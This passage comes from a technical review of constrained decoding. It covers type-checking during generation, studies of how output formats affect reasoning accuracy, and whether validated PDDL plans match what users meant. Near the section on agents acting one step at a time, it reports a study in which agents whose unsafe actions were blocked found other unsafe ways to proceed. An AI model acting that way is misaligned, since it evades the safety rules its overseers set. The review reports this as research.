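Mündler and colleagues block tokens that would make a type error unavoidable. In one example, a model has stored a number in a variable and is about to pass it to a function that accepts only text. Syntax rules allow this. The type-checking software searches for an operation that turns a number into text, finds "toString", and lets the model continue with it.

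This reduced compile errors by more than half, but the number of programs that worked rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Those percentages are relative, so a model that had solved 60 of 100 problems would now solve 62 or 63.

Type constraints helped more when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile, raising the number of working repairs by 37% on average. A likely reason is that every program in this test started with an error that a compiler catches, whereas most failures in ordinary programming tasks have other causes.

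*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends blocking to safety rules for C programs. Suppose a model has written "16 /" and is about to write "num". If num could be zero, the program might crash. The software passes the unfinished program to a *solver*, a tool that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It allows "num" only if the solver can show that num isn't zero at that point. When the solver can't decide, the software can reject the token or continue and check again later.

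Such rules can eliminate whole classes of crashes, but they cover only a small part of what a program is supposed to do. For example, a function that always returns zero would never divide by zero, even if it was meant to calculate an average.

### Does accuracy rise as the rules capture more of the task?

In theory, constrained decoding should make correct outputs more likely. As with labels, if every correct output is valid, ruling out the invalid ones divides the probability of a correct output by Z, the model's original probability of producing a valid output.

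Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are correct. If 90% satisfy the grammar, ruling out the rest raises accuracy to 33%. If 60% also satisfy the type rules, ruling out the rest raises accuracy to 50%. If 40% also pass some test cases, it rises to 75%. A rule that only correct outputs satisfied would raise accuracy to 100%, but checking that rule would require knowing the answer.

Blocking tokens doesn't reliably produce these gains. In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) had three sizes of the Qwen3 model turn questions about a scene into short programs that calculate the answer. They compared using no constraints, grammar rules alone, and grammar rules combined with rules about meaning. The rules about meaning require, for example, that an "and" step have exactly two inputs and that a step that filters objects receive a set of them.

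| Model size and rules enforced | Satisfied the rules about meaning | Gave the right answer | Right, as a share of those that satisfied the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, none | 4% | 2% | 54% |
| 4 billion, grammar | 49% | 28% | 58% |
| 4 billion, grammar and meaning | 74% | 36% | 49% |
| 8 billion, none | 60% | 39% | 64% |
| 8 billion, grammar | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| 8 billion, grammar and meaning | 80% | 40% | 50% |
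| 14 billion, none | 55% | 38% | 68% |
| 14 billion, grammar | 58% | 37% | 63% |
| 14 billion, grammar and meaning | 73% | 37% | 51% |

The last column assumes that every program with the right answer satisfied the rules, which is reasonable because the rules describe what a program needs in order to run.

The smallest model gained the most, because without constrained decoding it rarely wrote a program with correct syntax. For the largest model, enforcing the rules about meaning raised the number of programs that satisfied them by 15 in every 100, but raised the number that gave the right answer by less than 1 in 100. Programs that satisfied the rules were also less likely to be right than they were without enforcement.

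One possible reason is that the model may already have misread the question by the time the software forbids a token, and the next-best token continues the same mistaken program. The method also can't go back when it reaches a dead end, which may be why a quarter of the programs still broke the rules.

Loula and colleagues' results suggest that rules help most when they test the content of the answer. For database queries, their extra check tested only whether each column belonged to the table in question, and it raised accuracy by about 2 points. For the robot's goal, the software simulated a plan known to achieve the goal and checked that the model's version of the goal was true at the end. This comes close to comparing the output with the right answer, although a goal that left out one of the required blocks would still have passed.

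## Does requiring a format make a language model reason worse?

Asking a language model to reply in a format such as JSON can make it reason worse, probably because it writes out less of its reasoning. In the broadest comparison so far, most of the loss came from asking for the format, and blocking invalid tokens added a little more. Models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason first and format the answer afterward, and several recent commercial models lose little or nothing.

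### The dispute over the first results

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-text answers with answers in JSON and other formats, using five models common at the time. Some prompts asked for one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Other tests used JSON mode, a setting that companies offer for getting valid JSON. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

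| Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Choosing one of 49 medical diagnoses | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |

Requiring JSON lowered accuracy on the two reasoning tasks and raised it on the diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that a format helps a model choose from a list by limiting the possible answers.

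GPT-3.5 Turbo collapsed on the last-letter task in JSON mode because it always put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which sells software for structured generation. Kurt mainly objected that the JSON prompts were worse than the free-text prompts. One told Llama-3-8B that it "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt that showed the JSON format, then ran it with and without blocking. Blocking raised accuracy from 73% to 77% on the last-letter task and by smaller amounts on school math and a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them.

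This objection holds, because comparing a good prompt with a bad one can't isolate the effect of the format. But Kurt's reruns asked for JSON in both versions, so they could test whether blocking does harm but not whether asking for JSON does.

Kurt also criticized the use of a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of free-text replies, measured accuracy was 35% with a simple search pattern, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a broader set of patterns that Kurt wrote. This is a weak objection to the measurement of reasoning, because the simple pattern missed right answers that contained stray spaces or hyphens. The criticism matters more to developers, who would need a similar parser to use free text.

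Unreadable replies distorted some of the JSON scores. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on school math when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but 60% of those replies contained parsing errors. Parsing errors can't explain why Llama-3-8B fell from 70% to 28% on the last-letter task, because almost all of its JSON was readable.

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) repeated Kurt's tests with clearer prompts and removed the request for JSON from the free-text version. For Llama-3-8B, structured answers were again about as accurate as free text or better. For GPT-4o-mini, structured and free-text scores were within 1.4 points of each other on school math and last letters, but on the swapping puzzle free text scored 95.1% and an enforced schema 89.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, free text scored 92.7% and the schema 65.9%, a wider gap.

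So weak prompts caused much of the original loss, but better prompts didn't remove all of it. The models in this dispute are now out of date, and researchers still had to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

### When a format leaves no room to think

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some formats must harm reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do before writing each token. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit because each new token can build on earlier ones.

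Suppose a model is asked whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in one token. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly this way for maps of every size, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. A model allowed to write out its search before answering can solve the problem.

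The theorem covers only formats with a finite number of possible outputs, so it doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field. It would also apply to a model that answered "yes" or "no" immediately with no grammar, because the damage comes from the missing reasoning steps.

Their remedy is a grammar that allows any reasoning followed by an answer in the required form. The CRANE software lets the model write freely until it produces an opening mark, such as "<<", then enforces the grammar until the closing mark. The researchers tested this on word problems whose answer is a formula, such as the cost of renting a vehicle in terms of the hours and the hourly rate. The table gives the average across nine models.

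| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning and no constraint | 27.0% |
| Constraint that allows only the formula | 28.3% |
| Free reasoning and no constraint | 31.6% |
| Free reasoning, then a constrained formula (CRANE) | 36.7% |

Without reasoning, constrained answers were no less accurate than unconstrained ones. Free reasoning improved accuracy, and constraining the formula afterward improved it further. One reason for the second improvement is that about 11% of unconstrained formulas written after free reasoning had invalid syntax, compared with 6% for CRANE.

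Another task was translating statements into formal logic, using a grammar that already allowed reasoning inside comments. Enforcing that grammar from the first token gave higher accuracy than unconstrained reasoning for all three models tested, though one gained only half a point.

### Differences between models

Later experiments gave mixed results. JSONSchemaBench (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for constrained decoding software, found that constraints improved accuracy. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that the effect depended on their training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, often did better with constraints. Models further trained to follow instructions often did worse when writing an answer, but not when choosing a category. Schall and de Melo think that constraints push these models away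 from the natural language they would otherwise produce and into wording to which they assign lower probability.

A difference between two average scores can also mislead. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Simple comparisons showed gains, losses or no change, depending on the case. A causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 cases, though this doesn't prove that there was none. In three of the other five, the effect also involved the wording of the instructions. In further tests, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

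A format can change even answers that need no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test with requests such as "Name a tree". Asking for a structured reply made the answers slightly more predictable on average, though only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually.

### Separating the request from the blocking

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. It defines the tax as a model's score in free text minus its score with a required format. The study tested ten models on competition math, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using two data formats, JSON and XML, and two document formats, Markdown and LaTeX. The paper's example formats put the reasoning before the answer, so the loss doesn't come from a ban on reasoning or from answering too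 soon.

Each format was tested on the same prompts with and without blocking. The difference between free text and a format without blocking shows how asking for the format affects performance. Any further change when blocking is on shows the effect of enforcing the format. The table gives averages over the three reasoning tasks.

| Model | Score in free text | Change when asked for a format | Change when blocking also enforces it |
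|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

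The first six models have published weights, and all six lost accuracy. Testing each one on every task and format, with and without blocking, gave 144 comparisons with free text. Accuracy was significantly lower in 72 of these and significantly higher in 4. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about 7 significant differences in total.

To separate the two causes, Lee and colleagues looked at prompts that included both the grammar and worked examples. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. At least one of the two had a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, the effect was present before blocking, and in the other 3 it appeared only after blocking was added. Most of the loss remained even when the prompt included a full description of the format and examples.

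Blocking had a larger effect in some cases than these averages show. On the math problems, asking for JSON lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and blocking lowered them by a further 4.3.

The structured reply was shorter than the free-text reply to the same question 71% of the time. Models were most likely to lose a right answer when the format made their reply much shorter or much longer, and least likely when the length barely changed. This is only a correlation, but it was nearly the same with and without blocking, so the models seem to have changed how they worked in response to the request for a format.

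The loss extends to writing. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, another model rated the results 5 to 16 points lower than free text. Removing the LaTeX commands before rating made little difference, so the prose itself was worse.

### When a format helps

Most of the gains in these experiments have specific explanations. SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on the science questions in free text, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a format that restricted it to the allowed answers could raise its score without improving its reasoning. In free text, 16% of OLMo 3.1-32B's replies to the logic puzzles were guesses with almost no working, and requiring a reasoning field prevented these guesses.

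Some gains seem to come from better reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast solved more logic puzzles when they had to follow a format, and a manual review of 100 cases per model found that most of their free-text failures were real mistakes in logic. Lee and colleagues think the template helped the models keep track of the clues. Neither model improved consistently on the science questions.

Enforcement can also fail badly with an unfamiliar format. With enforced JSON, GPT-5.4 nano averaged 1.5 points above free text across the three tasks, but with enforced XML it lost 59 points on math. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same prompt. The newer model probably failed because OpenAI trained it for structured output mainly in JSON.

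### Are newer models immune?

Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested performed almost as well when asked for a format. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a loss in these models. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that requiring a format does the most harm when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do. Fan varied the complexity of the JSON and requested it in the prompt, without blocking invalid tokens. The table shows accuracy on difficult competition math.

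| Requested format | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with only an answer | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with one reasoning field | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with a list of steps | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Long JSON with many nested fields | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

Including a single reasoning field did not clearly harm any of the models. Leaving it out severely hurt GPT-4o's performance, which fits Banerjee and colleagues' argument. Haiku may have avoided the problem by reasoning outside the JSON, since nothing prevented it from doing so.

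The long format hurt all three, but for different reasons. In a separate run, 49% of Haiku's replies were cut off at a limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, close to the 88.7% it scored in free text. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, so raising it barely helped. Part of its loss came from the longer instructions. When Fan asked for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 53.7%, and JSON lowered it further to 34.3%.

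Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the long format. That result may be fragile, because in one set of tests its score with the long format was originally 93% but fell to 60% and 63% in two later reruns. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, though the model's scores in the other formats stayed stable. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable model tested, scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved 10 problems only in free text and 3 only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

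### Why do studies disagree about blocking?

Reddy and colleagues, whose measure of feasible mass appeared earlier, reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about the source of the harm. They also compared a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for JSON, and the JSON prompt with blocking, on the same kind of math problems. Across six models, average accuracy was 51.8% with the plain prompt, 48.7% with the JSON prompt, and 29.0% with blocking. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and adding blocking lowered it by almost 20 more.

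The two studies may have given models different amounts of room to reason. In the algebra example from the previous section, the JSON that Reddy and colleagues required had room only for the answer. If the math experiment used a similar schema, a model could have written its working outside the JSON, but only with blocking off. The formats that Lee and colleagues used had room for reasoning inside them, so a model could reason even with blocking on.

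Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that ten open models, including the recent Qwen3.5 family, did at least as well with invalid outputs blocked as without blocking, given the same prompt and format. Their proof that this should happen relies on the fact that blocking never makes a valid output less probable. The proof assumes that the model has already finished reasoning, so it doesn't cover changes in the reasoning.

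Some of the disagreement comes from how answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so their scores reflect the format errors that blocking prevents. Lee and colleagues count a right answer even when the format is broken. In their experiments, blocking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. A program that rejected invalid replies would probably have received more right answers with blocking than without it.

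The scoring method can also exaggerate how much a format lowers scores. Lee and colleagues first graded the math answers with a fixed program and found an average loss of 10.1 points, but the program often failed to recognize right answers in unfamiliar notation. When a language model did the grading instead, the loss shrank to 6.6 points.

Much of the benefit that Nguyen and colleagues report comes from rules about the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters on the last-letter task or a whole number from 0 to 999 on competition math. These rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4% and did so more consistently than rules about JSON syntax. Constraining the reasoning was riskier, since making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped but lowered one model's accuracy on competition math by 6.6%.

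### Reasoning first, formatting second

If a model reasons in free text and then converts its answer to the required format, the format can't shorten the reasoning. The conversion is also much easier than the reasoning, because the answer is already in the context and the model only has to copy it into the right field.

Reddy and colleagues call their version *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*. The model writes an unconstrained draft, then reads the question and the draft and produces the final answer with blocking on. In the algebra example, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.46 with blocking alone, but gave the right answer a probability close to 1 when it had a draft.

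On school math with strict JSON, drafting raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. On the harder math problems, it raised the average for all six models from 29.0% to 41.9%. The models averaged 51.8% with a plain prompt, so drafting closed a little over half of the gap.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-step method, in which the first request doesn't mention a format. Compared with reasoning and formatting in one step, it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2. It usually brought accuracy back to the level of free text or slightly above, perhaps because the second step gave the model another chance to correct its answer. With LaTeX output, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy for most models.

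They also let models reason in a hidden scratchpad before the structured reply. This nearly eliminated the loss on reasoning tasks, even though the prompt still asked for a format. The models did about as much hidden reasoning on a given question whether or not they had to use a format, and they rarely mentioned the format in it. But the scratchpad significantly worsened results in 11 of the 72 combinations and didn't fix the loss in writing quality.

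A second request roughly doubles the number of tokens. *In-Writing*, another method from Nguyen and colleagues, avoids most of this increase. The model reasons freely, and when it would normally end its reply, the software turns on blocking and has it add the answer in JSON. This took fewer than 15 extra tokens in their tests.

Whether a model does better by reasoning first or reasoning inside JSON can depend on the model. On the last-letter task, with constraints on the answer in both cases, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 89.9% when it reasoned first and 77.0% when it reasoned inside JSON. The older Qwen3-8B did better reasoning inside JSON, at 78.4% compared with 72.4%. The newer model's scores inside JSON also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, so it is again hard to separate the effect of a format from the effect of a bad prompt.

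### How much of the harm comes from the constraint?

By Lee and colleagues' averages, asking for a format accounts for about 70% of the performance loss in open models, and enforcing it accounts for about 30%. Those shares apply to formats that leave room for reasoning. When the format holds only the answer, enforcement can cause most of the loss, because it stops the model from working through the problem elsewhere in its reply.

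Even the part of the loss that comes from enforcement depends mostly on when the constraint applies. With the full prompt and blocking turned on, Qwen3-32B scored 3 to 11 points below free text on math when it had to reason inside the format. When it reasoned first and blocking applied only to the second step, it scored 1 to 3 points above free text. Both setups used the same grammars, so the syntax itself did not lower this model's scores once it had finished reasoning.

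## Does a valid plan do what was asked?

A valid plan does what the user wanted only if someone has described the task correctly. When people supply the right rules and goal, a program can reject every wrong plan. The best language models now solve about as many of these planning tasks as leading planning software. When a language model writes the description, a plan can pass every check and still solve the wrong problem. Newer models describe the wrong problem much less often, at least on simple tasks.

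A valid plan has passed a much harder test than valid JSON has, because the constraints on a plan describe what can happen in the world, while a grammar or schema restricts how an output looks.

### A delivery task

Suppose a van and a parcel are at a depot, and a user asks a robot to take the parcel to a shop and bring the van back. *Classical planning*, a branch of AI, describes such tasks with states, actions and a goal. A *state* is the set of facts true at one moment. At the start, these are "van at depot" and "parcel at depot". An *action* has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

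If add(a) contains the facts that action a makes true, and del(a) the facts it makes false, then a changes state s into

(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The standard language for this is the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file gives the rules, including every action's preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A program called a *planner* reads both files and searches for a plan.

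This three-step plan delivers the parcel:

| Step | Must be true first | Becomes true | Stops being true | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | Van at depot, parcel at depot | Parcel in van | Parcel at depot | Van at depot, parcel in van |
| Drive to the shop | Van at depot | Van at shop | Van at depot | Van at shop, parcel in van |
| Unload the parcel | Van at shop, parcel in van | Parcel at shop | Parcel in van | Van at shop, parcel at shop |

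### Four properties of a plan

People who call a plan "valid" or "correct" may mean any of these:

1. The description parses, so a planner can read it.
2. Every step is executable, because its preconditions are true when its turn comes.
3. The plan reaches the stated goal.
4. The stated goal and rules match what the person meant.

A parser can test whether the description is syntactically valid. A plan validator simulates the plan to test whether every step can be executed and whether the final state satisfies the goal. The usual validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004. No program can test whether the description matches what the person meant unless it has some other record of their intent.

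Suppose a language model turned the user's request into a problem file with the goal "parcel at shop". The three-step plan would pass the parser and VAL, but it would leave the van at the shop, and the user wanted the van back at the depot. If the goal had also included "van at depot", VAL would have rejected the plan, and adding a fourth step, driving back to the depot, would have fixed it.

A mistake in the rules can be just as hard to see. Suppose the goal is complete, but the model omits the rule that driving away makes "van at depot" false. After the drive, the simulated van is in both places. The three-step plan now satisfies the full goal, so VAL accepts it. An extra rule that a vehicle can be in only one place would expose this mistake, but it wouldn't expose an incomplete goal.

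### What checking adds when the rules are right

In 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They proposed *LLM-Modulo*, in which a model suggests a plan and outside checkers test it. If the plan fails, the checkers report the faults and the model tries again.

The loop works because a validator is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts an invalid plan. If a model gets a plan right 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will find a valid plan within five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In the other 17% of cases, the user gets no plan rather than an invalid one. A model can't reliably replace the validator. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' criticism of their own plans made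 the plans worse, while a sound outside checker improved them.

Language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared models with planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains of an international planning competition. The models received the PDDL files and had no tools. The researchers checked every plan with VAL and discarded those that failed. They also made a second version of the tasks with random strings in place of all the meaningful names, which makes no difference to a planner.

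| Solver | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the planners in some domains and much worse in others. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. It also needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core.

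Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. Few people could check such a plan by reading it. VAL makes the results usable because it confirms that each of Gemini's 245 valid plans works under the given rules and identifies all 115 of its failures.

Discarding invalid plans is different from forcing each step to be legal. Suppose a model plans to drive to the shop and unload the parcel, but forgets to load it. A validator rejects the whole plan, and the model starts again from the depot. Software that only blocks illegal steps would allow the drive and then forbid the unloading, leaving an empty van at the shop. If the van had fuel for only one trip, that legal first step would already have made the goal impossible. Constrained decoding has the same weakness. If "Greece" is the only permitted answer that starts with "Gre", a model that has written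 "Gre" can only finish with "Greece". Blocking illegal steps also doesn't ensure progress towards the goal, since a van could drive back and forth all day without breaking a rule.

### Agents that act one step at a time

An agent that acts while it plans can't discard a plan it has half carried out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how much this matters. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Ten of the tasks were impossible. They kept the PDDL versions hidden so that VAL could check every action against the true rules.

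In the offline tests, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the online tests, it used tools to inspect or change the current state, and one illegal action ended the attempt. The study included 1,200 offline and 600 online attempts, with six prompting methods and three agent designs.

The best combination solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline, while the best result online was 40%. Acting online shouldn't have been harder, because an agent can read the task, write a full plan and then carry it out. But the agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and illegal actions ended about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. Adding a second copy of the model to criticize each proposed action didn't help.

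Illegal steps caused most of the offline failures too, but some plans were legal throughout and still missed the goal. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered directly, 45% of its plans for solvable tasks were executable, but only 25% reached the goal.

These percentages are weak evidence of how the best current models perform. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which don't reason at length before answering, because the prompting methods and agent designs were meant for such models.

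They suggest that a validator should intercept illegal actions before they happen so that the agent can try something else, but they leave open whether agents would then recover. Such a validator also wouldn't detect that a task is impossible. The models correctly labeled tasks impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 came from a single task in which the robot could never pick anything up. The models wrongly labeled a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

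Some evidence suggests that blocking single actions doesn't produce good plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce rules for agents. In one study, blocking stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding comes from one study and needs replication.

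### When a model writes the goal

In all these experiments, the checker had the right rules and goal. Many systems instead use a language model to translate a user's request into PDDL, then run a planner on the result. The planner can guarantee that its plan is valid, but only for the problem the model wrote.

Zuo, Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often models write a problem file that matches an English description of the task. They gave the models the description and a correct domain file. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

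Different files can describe the same problem, so comparing them word for word wouldn't work. The objects may have different names, and a goal may leave out facts that follow from the others. For example, if a goal puts every ball in a room, the robot's grippers must be empty, even if the file doesn't include that fact. The researchers' program therefore adds all such implied facts to both goals. It then tries to match the objects in one file with those in the other so that the starting states and goals are the same.

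Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About 70 of every 100 files would therefore have led a planner to a valid plan for the wrong task.

Some of these errors had little to do with the user's request. The models often labeled objects with types, such as "block", that the supplied rules didn't use, probably because other versions of the same domains do. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

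Dantas and colleagues summarize the benchmark by saying that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations are correct, but those figures are the results of two particular models. The higher figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the benchmark's own examples.

Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 60 Planetarium problems. Each model could revise its PDDL file up to twice after feedback from a parser, a planner, VAL and a language model acting as a critic.

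| Model | Files that passed every check | Files that described the right problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The feedback contributed little to the high scores, since GPT-5.5 was right on 93% of first attempts and Opus on 97%. In three other domains, revision in response to feedback raised the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that passed every check from 40% to 42%, but lowered the share that matched the reference file from 67% to 57%.

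The two stronger models did worse at matching the reference on tasks that involve quantities and durations, such as fuel or travel time. Between 93% and 100% of their files passed every check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. Some of the rest may still be correct, because the comparison on these tasks allows different object names but not different ways of saying the same thing. However, Rosa and colleagues did find real mistakes on such tasks, including files that lacked starting quantities or instructions about what to minimize. A planner would also accept a file with an instruction to find the shortest route when the user wanted the cheapest.

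The critic was supposed to catch what the other checks miss, but its verdict gave almost no information about whether a file was right. The researchers judged 24 files themselves and agreed with the critic on 13. Of the 12 files the critic had accepted, 9 were faithful to the description, and of the 12 it had rejected, 8 were also faithful.

Real requests may be harder than these tests suggest, because most of the descriptions were worded much like the PDDL. Huang and Zhang (2025) found in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* that models did worse as descriptions became more natural. People also ask for things that PDDL can't express. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes a test with 90 goals written by a company's employees. Its designers made sure that PDDL couldn't express half of them, so any valid file for those goals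 is a silent error.

Enforcing PDDL's grammar through constrained decoding doesn't solve the problem either. Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) found in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* that it made open models with fewer than 50 billion parameters worse at producing PDDL.

### When a model writes the rules

Writing the rules is harder than writing the goal, because people leave so much unsaid. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, asked models to write domain files for 101 domains. The descriptions named each action and roughly what it was for, such as moving a robot from one place to another, but left the model to work out the preconditions and effects. (Whether a model has learned its environment's rules without writing them down is a separate question.)

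DeepSeek-R1 did best. On its first attempt, 72% of its files were valid. Its F1 scores, which measure how closely its files matched the reference files, were 58% for preconditions and 59% for effects. After up to three rounds of correcting syntax errors, 89% of the files were valid, and the scores rose to 65% and 67%.

The files that needed correcting seem to have been much worse than the others. Invalid files appear to score zero, so the 72% that were valid from the start must have averaged about 80% on preconditions. If correction left those files alone, the newly valid ones averaged only about 44%. As in the receipt example, enforcement raised overall accuracy but made a typical usable output less reliable.

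In a manual review of another model's errors, most came from leaving out a necessary precondition or effect. A syntax checker can't detect these omissions, but trying out the rules can reveal them. In Hu, Xia and colleagues' *Agent2World* (2025), one agent writes tests for the rules and another uses the rules to attempt tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini, this system produced valid files 93% of the time and scored 64% on preconditions, compared with 78% and 49% when the model received only syntax corrections.

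A file that differs from the reference may still work, so running the resulting plan in the real environment is a better test. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 106 problems. An agent wrote both the rules and the goal, a planner found a plan, and the researchers ran the plan in a simulation of the true environment that the agent never saw. The table shows the results for DeepSeek v4 Flash with different sets of tools.

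| Tools available to the agent | Invalid file | No plan found | Plan that fails | Plan that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Plus syntax checks and a planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Plus a check of the plan against the description | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

The syntax checks and planner reduced visible failures from 19 to 5. Of the 14 cases that no longer failed visibly, 5 became working plans and 9 became plans that looked fine but failed. The last tool, another language model, compared the finished plan with the user's description and cut the number of failing plans from 28 to 9. Each setup ran only once, so small differences between the rows could be due to chance.

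In one of the four domains, a robot has to move colored rings between pegs, and the description doesn't mention that a ring can't move while another ring is on top of it. Models often left that rule out, and the planner then produced plans that pulled rings from the bottom of a stack. Adding the last check, against the description, raised the share of ring problems that ended with a working plan from 40% to 93%.

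Laule and colleagues hid the PDDL files from the model that checked the plan, so that it would judge by the description and common sense instead of by rules that might be wrong. The method's success still depended on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, 31 of the 106 problems ended with a failed plan.

### The same gap in formal mathematics

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a statement into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the Lean statement compiles, it is well-formed, and if its proof passes, it is true. Neither check shows that it means the same as the original.

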